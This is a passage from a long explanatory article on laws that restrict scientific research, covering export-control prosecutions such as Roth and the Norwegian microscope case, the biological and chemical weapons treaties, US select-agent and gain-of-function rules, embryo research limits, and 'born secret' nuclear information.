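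Norway uses the same exemption and tries to make it more precise with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that runs from basic principles to a finished system. Its foreign ministry treats levels 1 and 2 as basic research and levels 5 to 9 as too applied for the exemption, and it judges levels 3 and 4 case by case. In the ministry's example, a foreign guest researcher on a level 1 soil science project spends a fifth of the time improving a listed instrument. The improvement is at level 6, so that work may need a licence even though the rest does not.

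The American approach creates a security risk, though, because it gives the most freedom to research that anyone in the world can read, including research that would help a weapons programme. The government can still classify such work or refuse to fund it, but export law does little to stop researchers from sharing it.

### John Reece Roth and the drone project

The best-known academic to go to prison under these laws is John Reece Roth, a plasma researcher at the University of Tennessee. In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that Roth partly owned, to develop plasma actuators for military drones. The actuators use electrically charged air to change the flow over a wing. Roth worked on the project as a consultant and brought in two graduate students.

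One of them, Xin Dai, was Chinese. The company's Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's, objected at first, so he and Roth agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data at the company and that Dai would work at the university without it. This arrangement failed, and Dai gained access to the project's weekly reports. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, also had access to a test rig the company had developed for the project.

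According to *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), the Sixth Circuit's judgment on his appeal, Roth knew that this kind of Air Force funding came with export controls, and he signed a subcontract acknowledging that they applied to the second phase of the work. The contracts barred foreign nationals from the project. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data was controlled and that nothing from the second phase could go to China.

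In May 2006 Roth went to China to lecture. He took a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop that contained a related proposal with controlled data from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth asked Dai to send a paper containing project data, and Dai emailed it through a Chinese professor's account.

The government charged Roth with conspiracy, 15 unlicensed exports and wire fraud, and a jury convicted on all 17 counts in 2008. On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the next tests would have used a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in January 2011, holding that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew the exports were unlawful, but not that Roth knew the data was on the Munitions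 List. The judges acknowledged that an older decision from another appeals court seemed to require proof that the defendant knew an item was on the list.

Roth began a four-year sentence in January 2012. Sherman, who pleaded guilty and helped the prosecution, got 14 months. The government did not prosecute the university, which had reported the violations when it learned of them.

The charges against Roth covered an email, the students' access and the documents in Roth's luggage, so the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, oversimplifies when it describes Roth as having gone to prison "simply for emailing a draft conference paper". Roth seems to have sincerely thought that the science was public and that the rules were silly, but this was a weapons project, and Roth had agreed to restrictions that ruled out the fundamental research exclusion. The case is therefore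 a poor example of a scientist committing a crime by accident. However, the prosecution didn't have to show that China or Iran learned anything useful, which should worry other scientists.

### The Norwegian microscope case

A prosecution in Norway had a much weaker basis. A German-Iranian professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim invited four Iranian doctoral students as guest researchers. In late 2018 and early 2019, the students used a scanning electron microscope, a common instrument in materials science for examining surfaces. Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (2022) reports that the university found out when a colleague complained that the laboratory was too busy. The professor had told senior staff about three of the four guests, but not that they would use the microscope, according to Pesquisa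 FAPESP's *Norwegian court convicts scientist who let Iranian students use microscope*.

Prosecutors charged the professor with breaking export controls, the sanctions on Iran and data breach law, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The guests had examined metal alloys, and some alloys are useful in enrichment centrifuges. According to Arab News' *Norway charges professor with violating sanctions on Iran*, the prosecutor argued that the knowledge could help Iran's nuclear programme, but did not claim that it had.

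Prosecutors asked for 18 months in prison. In November 2022 Oslo District Court sentenced the professor to eight months, four fewer than it would otherwise have imposed, because the department had no clear rules for the microscope. Forskerforum, a Norwegian magazine for researchers, reported in December 2023 that an appeal court had overturned the conviction and acquitted the professor of both the export and the sanctions charges. The appeal judges found that the professor and the guests needed no licence to use the microscope, because their work was basic research and knowledge of how to use the microscope was already public.

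The professor was acquitted four years after the arrest, but had already lost their job at NTNU and was working at a university in Qatar when convicted. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that the case ended the professor's academic career.

The foreign ministry's 2025 guide would have made the rules clearer, but it might not have prevented the case. It confirms that ordinary use of a listed instrument needs no licence, but warns that examining some materials, such as high-performance aluminium alloys, can require one. A professor in the same position today would still have to decide whether the work was basic research, and prosecutors could still disagree. The guide also describes a new exemption that lets universities share listed technology within Norway with citizens of European Economic Area and NATO countries, but this would not have covered the Iranian guests.

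### Ron Fouchier's flu paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 the team prepared to publish its methods and results in the American journal *Science*.

H5N1 was on the EU's dual-use list, so the technology for developing or producing it was controlled too. Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to the journal would be an export and would need a licence. Fouchier threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest on 24 April 2012. The licence arrived three days later, and the paper came out in June.

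The medical centre went to court anyway, because it didn't want to have to ask permission for future papers. Fouchier argued that the work was basic research into how flu viruses become airborne, and that the methods were already public. He also argued that the researcher should decide whether research is basic, and that the government should step in only to correct mistakes.

In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on every point. It held that exemptions should be narrow because the regulation is meant to stop the spread of weapons. It found that the research was not basic, because making a virus transmissible through the air was a practical goal. It also found that the paper was not in the public domain, because its results were new even though its methods were known. The judges accepted that requiring a licence could hamper science to some extent but gave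 more weight to non-proliferation.

The Dutch government had argued that *Science* would not have accepted the paper if its contents were already public. This is surely right, but the same is true of nearly every scientific paper. If novelty takes a paper out of the public domain exemption, then the exemption doesn't help anyone publishing a discovery, and they are exempt only if their research counts as basic.

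The appeal court in Amsterdam avoided the question. In 2015 it annulled the 2013 judgment and dismissed Fouchier's appeal, concluding that the minister should have rejected the original objection as inadmissible. Fouchier had already received the licence, without conditions, and published the paper, so a ruling could have helped only with hypothetical future papers. Scott and colleagues point out that the outcome was arguably a victory for Fouchier, because the annulment removed an unfavourable precedent. But virologists still did not know whether future manuscripts would need a licence.

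The licence requirement also creates practical problems. Charatsis asks who the exporter is when an author in Rotterdam sends a paper to an editor, who forwards it to reviewers in other countries. Naming an "end user" makes little sense for an article that anyone can read. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. The wait for one famous paper was only three days, but waits might be much longer if officials had to read all of them.

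The US government asked an advisory board to review Fouchier's paper and a similar one from Wisconsin, rather than using export controls. Norway's foreign ministry (Utenriksdepartementet) takes a middle position. A scientific paper can need a licence if no exemption applies, but the ministry expects this in very few cases.

### Do these controls punish ordinary collaboration?

Some of the evidence for controlling knowledge is strong. Between 1996 and 2016, a space science centre in India, set up after a United Nations mission, admitted 30 North Korean students. UN investigators found that several of them had ties to North Korea's sanctioned weapons programmes, as Scott and colleagues recount. Customs checks for missile parts would not have caught this kind of transfer. In *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, HK-dir, Norway's directorate for higher education,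 also warns that foreign actors try to obtain Norwegian underwater and materials technology for military use, partly by placing their own citizens in advanced research groups.

Other cases that people cite in favour of the controls are less relevant to sharing research. Wentong Cai, a graduate student in microbiology at Iowa State University, used a university email address and letterhead to order military-grade sensors, supposedly for laboratory work. Cai and a cousin planned to smuggle them to China. They got 18 and 24 months in prison. Both deserved prosecution, but a case about lying to smuggle hardware is very weak evidence on whether a professor should need a licence to train a foreign student.

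*Issues in Science and Technology* criticizes authorities for treating research as suspicious because it involves something on a list, and for considering whether the knowledge is basic or already public only when a scientist is defending against prosecution. It proposes asking those questions first and assessing the danger of each case individually. This seems right for the Norwegian prosecution, since the exemptions that freed the professor already existed in 2019 and an official who applied them then could have saved four years. The proposal is less convincing as a general system, because scientists can't look up an official's judgment of risk the way they can a tensile strength on a list.

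The critics have a stronger case about the effect on people who are never taken to court. After the NTNU case, universities became much more cautious. Nils Halberg, a biomedical researcher in Bergen, described waiting so long for a licence to hire a Chinese scientist that the delay put the project's funding at risk. Halberg said that it becomes tempting to pick a slightly weaker candidate who can start sooner. In 2023 the research institute NORCE decided to stop all hiring from Iran, China, Russia and other "red" countries. NTNU's technology faculties received 234 applications from Iran, China and Russia in 2022 and hired one person, according to a count that Forskerforum reported. Such a low number suggests that nationality mattered, but it doesn't measure the effect of export law, because some of those applicants would have lost to better candidates anyway.

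No statute required NORCE to do this. A licence system is supposed to separate the few dangerous transfers from the many harmless ones, and a university that refuses every Iranian applicant no longer makes that distinction. But universities have an incentive to refuse, because they face no penalty for turning away a good student and can face a police investigation for admitting the wrong one. In its response to an earlier proposal, NTNU (2022), the university had asked the government for separate rules for research because it thought the planned controls were badly suited to how research works.

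## Which biological and chemical experiments are forbidden or need permission?

The laws against biological and chemical weapons restrict experiments themselves, whereas export controls usually restrict only who scientists can share them with. The weapons laws are based on two treaties that allow work with dangerous substances for peaceful purposes and forbid it for hostile ones. Because purposes are hard to check, governments have since added lists, registration schemes and some outright bans.

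### Two treaties with the same basic rule

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's guide, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, they promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. Because this rule, called the general-purpose criterion, allows agents whose type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose, the ICRC's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, describes the ban as "not absolute". A vaccine laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria, for example, but it could not justify a tonne of dried spores.

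The criterion covers organisms that nobody has discovered or built yet, so governments don't have to keep banning new variants as they appear, as US drug officials did with fentanyl. But it leaves scientists uncertain, because they can't look up how many vials are allowed.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research, though some summaries wrongly list it among the things the treaty bans. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but negotiators dropped that part. A purely theoretical study of how to make a virus deadlier therefore probably doesn't break the treaty, unless it is a step in developing a weapon. But biologists usually have to grow an organism to study it, and the treaty does cover production.

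Governments can interpret "protective" purposes broadly in defence research. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents, to learn how well it would work. US officials regarded this as defensive. Critics replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention separately bans weapons and delivery equipment, with no exception for protective work. The Convention has no inspectors to take up such a dispute. The lack of inspectors had also helped the Soviet Union run a huge weapons programme after it joined. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

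The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same criterion but explicitly lists research among the "purposes not prohibited", alongside industrial, agricultural and medical uses, according to the text published by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The bigger difference is that the chemical treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and an international body to inspect the sites that handle them. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas, and the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin.

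The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows each country to hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It then sets limits for each type of facility:

| Facility | Permitted purposes | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | All four | The national total of 1 tonne; no reaction vessel over 100 litres | National approval, declarations, inspection |
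| One further facility per country | Protective | 10 kg a year | National approval, declarations, inspection |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | National approval, declarations, inspection |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No declaration or inspection under the treaty |

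The exemption for ordinary laboratories is generous. About ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so the 100 grams the exemption allows is roughly 10,000 lethal doses. The negotiators were mainly worried about armies, which need tonnes. National law can be stricter. The exemption does not cover protective work such as testing gas masks, and it is unclear whether a study of nerve agent antidotes counts as protective or medical.

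Governments have relaxed the treaty once when it interfered with ordinary science. Both countries must normally give 30 days' notice before one sends the other any Schedule 1 chemical. This was a nuisance for laboratories that use tiny amounts of saxitoxin to test shellfish for poison. The rule changed in October 1999, according to the edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* published by its inspection body, the OPCW. A country can now send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes and give notice at the time of transfer.

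### Possession, registration and approval in US law

US law applies the general-purpose criterion to individuals by making it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification. The biological weapons chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* limits this offence to agents that someone has taken from nature or grown. Ranchers whose soil contains anthrax spores commit no crime unless they collect or culture the spores without a peaceful reason.

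The government can also act without a criminal trial. It can seize suspicious material with a warrant, or without one in an emergency, and it can ask a civil court to forbid the work. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the scientist had no peaceful justification for holding the material. But if the government seizes a culture only because its type or quantity looks unjustified, the owner has to prove a peaceful purpose as a defence.

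Anyone who holds select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the federal list, must register as well as have a reason for holding them. The list goes back to a case in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white supremacist links, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud for misleading the supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents, and in 2002 it made unregistered possession a crime. A laboratory that registers today must pass inspections, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

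Registered scientists need separate approval for some experiments. One is making plague bacteria resistant to a drug that doctors use against plague, if the bacteria are not known to acquire that resistance naturally. The rule, eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, also forbids anyone to possess the products of an unapproved experiment. Another restricted experiment, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiment Guidance*, is building DNA carrying the genes for any toxin that kills half the test animals at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. So far only botulinum toxin genes meet this threshold.

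These rules are quite easy to follow because they name the organism and the change, but they cover nothing else. A scientist who makes an unlisted virus more dangerous needs no approval under them.

U.S. law makes it a separate offence to make or possess the smallpox virus. Congress justified the ban in 2004 by finding that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to possess the virus without government authorization. The ban also covers any derivative of variola major, the more lethal form of the virus, that keeps more than 85% of the gene sequence.

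That definition worried scientists who worked on related viruses, because pox viruses share much of their DNA and a literal reading might have covered vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that the offence covers only viruses that cause smallpox and viruses that people make from variola major or its components. The offence does not cover cowpox, vaccinia or horsepox. A Canadian team assembled horsepox from mail-ordered DNA in a study published in 2018, and critics feared that the methods would help someone make smallpox.

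### Thomas Butler's plague samples

The best-known prosecution of an American pathogen researcher began in January 2003, when Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria had disappeared from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock to investigate. After long questioning, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and accused the agents of misleading him. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

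Butler had collected plague samples from patients in Tanzania and brought them back to Texas. Prosecutors charged him with 69 counts, including smuggling the samples into the United States, moving them around the country illegally and lying to the FBI. Dozens of the counts concerned money from drug companies' clinical trials, which prosecutors said he had diverted from the university.

In December 2003 the jury acquitted Butler of smuggling and of lying to the FBI, but convicted him on 47 other counts. Of these, 44 concerned money and three concerned a single FedEx parcel, in which Butler had sent plague samples back to Tanzania without an export licence, labelled as laboratory materials. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, far less than the sentencing guidelines recommended, citing his medical research. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

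Many scientists saw the case as a warning that honestly reporting a loss could end a career. They were partly right, since investigators would probably never have looked at Butler's contracts if he had not reported the vials missing. But the convictions had little to do with the select agent rules. None was for the new offence of unregistered possession, and the parcel to Tanzania would have needed a licence under ordinary export law.

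### The 2026 ban on funding dangerous experiments

Plague was a known threat, and Butler wasn't accused of making it worse. A harder problem is research that creates a threat by giving a pathogen new abilities. This is what people usually mean by gain-of-function research, although the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that the term covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often happen in nature.

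For years the US government reviewed experiments with dangerous biological agents but did not ban them. From 2012, federal agencies gave special review to projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy added duties for universities. The government also paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, and lifted the pause in 2017 when it introduced a separate review for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

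A policy of May 2024 combined these reviews. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it required special review for more studies but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. Universities had already drawn up plans to comply with the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

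The replacement came out on 28 July 2026. The U.S. Government now refuses to fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules;
2. weakening the immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
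3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or heavy losses of a major crop. Work that meets both tests is dangerous gain-of-function research.

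This list of outcomes closely follows the 2012 policy, and Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the list to the National Research Council's 2004 report. The changes are that the outcomes now apply to any biological agent and lead to a ban on funding. In the scientific societies' summary, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the research's possible consequences.

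A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can still receive funding after a review. Suppose a virologist wants to swap surface proteins between two bat coronaviruses to learn which ones can enter human cells. The swap might change which species the virus infects. The virologist must assess the project before applying and attest to the result in writing. If the project may fall into either category, the virologist and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, the virologist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.

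These documents then go to a new government-wide review body, which should answer within 90 days where feasible. An emergency review takes 30 days or less. The agency can fund the work only if the body concludes that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The university committee must check funded projects at least once a year.

A scientist who thinks a project is harmless must also attest to that, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of these negative answers each year. A university official certifies that every application is truthful. Up to five years of federal funding is at stake, so a scientist in doubt has a strong incentive to answer "potential", and the review body may receive many harmless projects.

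The policy also restricts international research of concern. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern" (the 2025 order gave China and Iran as examples), or research abroad by an institution or person on a government list. This funding ban applies regardless of how dangerous the research is, so it covers studies of wheat as well as Ebola. In other countries with weak oversight, agencies may fund work that could threaten health or security only after assessing the risk and the institution's ability to manage it.

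The White House policy on high-risk life sciences exempts purely computational biology unless it involves a listed country, institution or person. A researcher may use software to design a more transmissible virus, but the policy covers proposals to build that virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor artificial intelligence in biology, but that the policy does not call for banning its use in hazardous projects.

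Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, calculates that the policy's review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, although another part of the policy allows agencies 180 days. The suspension that began in 2025 continues until the review body and the guidance both exist. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had its own rules.

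### Is the definition clear enough to follow?

The main argument for the ban is that a laboratory accident with an enhanced pathogen could kill people worldwide who had no say in the experiment. For some experiments, even a small chance of that outweighs anything the scientists might learn. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) presents the policy as the first explicit ban on such work. Bhattacharya directs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The US health department (HHS) adds that taxpayers should not pay for the banned work, in the United States or abroad.

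Supporters also have a good argument against lists. The 2012 policy listed 15 agents, none of them a coronavirus, so it did not cover an experiment that made a bat coronavirus more infectious to people. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against this kind of research, argues that no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. He also welcomes the requirement that lead scientists assess their own work, since they know it best.

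Most of the objections concern the wording. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous and the penalty is high. It warns that the ban could stop work the country needs for future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

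Gronvall's claim about motive is hard to assess, but some people who want tighter rules also worry about the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long called for more control of this research and cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. After reading the 2026 policy, he told Reardon that it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

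The policy's text supports this criticism. Drug companies routinely grow a virus in the presence of a new antiviral to see how it becomes resistant, and the Food and Drug Administration asks them to do it. Resistance is the third outcome on the policy's list, so whether the work is banned depends on whether it "could" have serious consequences for society, which is arguable for an influenza virus. A footnote adds that the benefits of research towards medical countermeasures should be weighed against those consequences, but the policy doesn't specify who weighs them or whether a large enough benefit exempts an experiment from the ban.

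The boundary between banned research and research that needs review is also unclear. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is banned, while work that "has the potential" for one may proceed after review. The policy defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider "non-trivial" but does not define substantial risk. It describes the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" potentially dangerous research, although such research cannot be funded without one. Baer lists the boundary first among the questions the policy leaves open. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt one transparent set of objective criteria, which would restore some of the predictability that a list provides.

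Other critics doubt that the ban is needed. Allen Segal of the ASM told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee fills. The coronavirus example is one answer to Doran's question. Safe facilities and training make accidents less likely, but they don't stop someone from copying a published method.

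Ordinary laboratory safety rules are also getting broader. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would replace its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on engineered DNA. The new policy would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk work.

### States that ban the work itself

The federal ban does not cover a company that takes no federal money, but Florida forbids some of the same experiments whoever pays for them. A 2023 state law prohibits research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The state health department can ask a court to stop a violation. Scientists who apply for state or local money must disclose whether their project is research of this kind.

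Florida's ban is stronger than the federal policy but covers much less. It applies only to microbes whose transmissibility or virulence someone has enhanced, and that are likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It doesn't cover naturally occurring strains or diseases of crops and livestock.

A similar bill failed in Wisconsin, where it would have mattered more because Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had carried out one of the two airborne bird flu studies of 2011. The other was the Dutch study that led to the licence dispute. A state ban also does little to protect residents from a pandemic, since a pandemic virus that escapes in Wisconsin will still reach Florida. Congress could ban the research nationally, but its best-known recent proposal, the Risky Research Review Act, would give a new board power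 only over federal funding.

### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

Embryo law offers an example of a research ban with a measurable limit. The limit is a number of days, which anyone can count, whereas experts can disagree about whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk".

The British limit came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Its members disagreed about the moral status of the embryo but wanted a rule that scientists could not stretch. They chose 14 days because that is about when the primitive streak appears, a faint groove that marks the future axis of the body. After it forms, an embryo rarely splits into twins. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids keeping an embryo once the streak has appeared. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting any time the embryo was frozen,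 even if nobody can see it.

For 26 years the limit restricted almost nobody, because embryos in the laboratory died after about a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for 12 to 13 days and then ended the experiments. The Cambridge team would have broken the law by continuing much longer. The New York team was following international guidelines, since US federal law does not forbid embryo research. Congress has instead refused since 1996 to fund research that creates or destroys embryos, much like the gain-of-function policy.

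German law protects embryos from fertilisation. Under the Embryo Protection Act of 1990, anyone who uses an embryo for a purpose other than its own preservation, or fertilises an egg for research, faces up to three years in prison. A separate law of 2002 lets German scientists import embryonic stem cells with official approval if foreign laboratories derived them before a cut-off date, now May 2007. German scientists can therefore study cells that it would have been a crime to derive in Germany. This looks inconsistent, but the law's defenders argue that a fixed date in the past keeps German demand from causing the destruction of more embryos.

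In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules prohibited this, but it was not a specific crime, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Since March 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Scientists may still edit embryos that they never implant, but ethical guidelines from 2003 limit this research to the first 14 days of the embryo's development.

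Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on growing human embryos has increased now that scientists can grow them for that long. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which writes the field's guidelines, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments in 2021 and called for public discussion. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in November 2024, but only Parliament can change the law.

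The scientific argument for a 28-day limit is that the heart and nervous system begin to form, and some birth defects start, in the third and fourth weeks. Researchers can rarely observe this period now, whereas they can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Opponents reply that the 14-day limit was a promise to people who dislike embryo research, and that moving it as soon as it restricts anyone suggests the next limit will move too. The objection has some merit, but Warnock's committee chose 14 days when nobody knew what researchers could learn from studying the third week.

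Scientists have also found a way round the limit by growing structures from stem cells, without eggs or sperm. In 2023 several groups made ones that resembled human embryos at up to about 14 days. The British Act was not written with these embryo models in mind, and researchers in Britain follow a voluntary code published in 2024. Australia's regulator decided that one type of model met the legal definition of an embryo, so scientists there need a licence to make it.

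## Can a discovery be secret from the moment it is made?

Export law mostly lets scientists publish open research, but the US Atomic Energy Act makes no such exception for Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created. A physicist who designed a better bomb alone, using only library books, could go to prison for publishing the design.

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act created a category of information called Restricted Data and put a civilian commission in charge of it. A new Act in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but kept the category with small changes. The Department of Energy now administers it.

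The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, which follows the 1954 Act, covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or whether an official has ever seen it, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, the definition covers even a new way of arranging fuel in an ordinary power station, until the government releases it.

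Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides, under a presidential order, that it needs protection. The government must also own or control the information, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains. An official therefore can't use the order to classify a private chemist's recipe for a new explosive, although export controls may apply to it. Ordinary classification can also expire automatically on a set date, while Restricted Data stays secret until an authorised person declassifies it.

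### Who decides what is secret?

The department's regulations are milder than the statute. When new information falls within the definition, officials presume it is classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification reviews it. Under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the director has to consider whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify the information.

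Under the regulations, officials also presume that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are classified even if the weapon has been retired. They may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

As an extra safeguard for private research, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register without revealing the details. According to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, the department adopted this rule in the late 1990s after public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all.

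This leaves a gap between the regulation and the statute. If a private physicist published a weapon design before the Secretary had signed anything, the defence could argue that it was not yet Restricted Data. Prosecutors could reply that the statutory definition makes no exception for private work. No court seems to have decided the question.

The safeguard is also easier to remove than the statute. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made many of the department's regulations expire unless officials renewed them. The classification rules would have had five years. The department withdrew the measure after critical comments, before it took effect. But Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal with the same goal is still pending. If the classification rules lapsed, the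 statute's much broader definition would remain.

### A private invention that became secret

The best-known use of the power over private research concerns uranium enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher proportion. Since 1992, an Australian company, Silex Systems, has been developing a way to separate the isotopes with lasers. In 1996, the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to develop it further.

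In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that parts of the process were now Restricted Data. Officials worried that the process could help someone make weapons material as well as reactor fuel. Research continued after classification, and in 2012 the US nuclear regulator licensed a commercial plant to use the process, though nobody built it.

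The head of the classification office remembered at least one other case in which the government had classified private information under the Act, and it also involved separating isotopes with lasers. Secrecy News, which had first described SILEX as the only case, published a correction. Such cases are rare partly because few private organisations work on these subjects. They are also little guide to what would happen to a scientist who refused to cooperate, since the owners of SILEX did not contest the decision.

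A scientist who did refuse would face heavy penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help "any foreign nation", including an ally, can go to prison for life. Until 1969 the maximum penalty was death. Someone without that intention can still get up to ten years if they had "reason to believe" the data would be used for either purpose. The offence also applies to people who obtained the information lawfully.

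Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information, so a leak doesn't make it legal to share. People with official access must not confirm that a published claim is accurate, because their comments could do more damage than the original leak.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government used the Act against people who did object. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works from published articles, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wrote an article about it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and stopped the public from debating nuclear weapons.

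On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused and said they would publish unless a court stopped them, so the government sued on 8 March.

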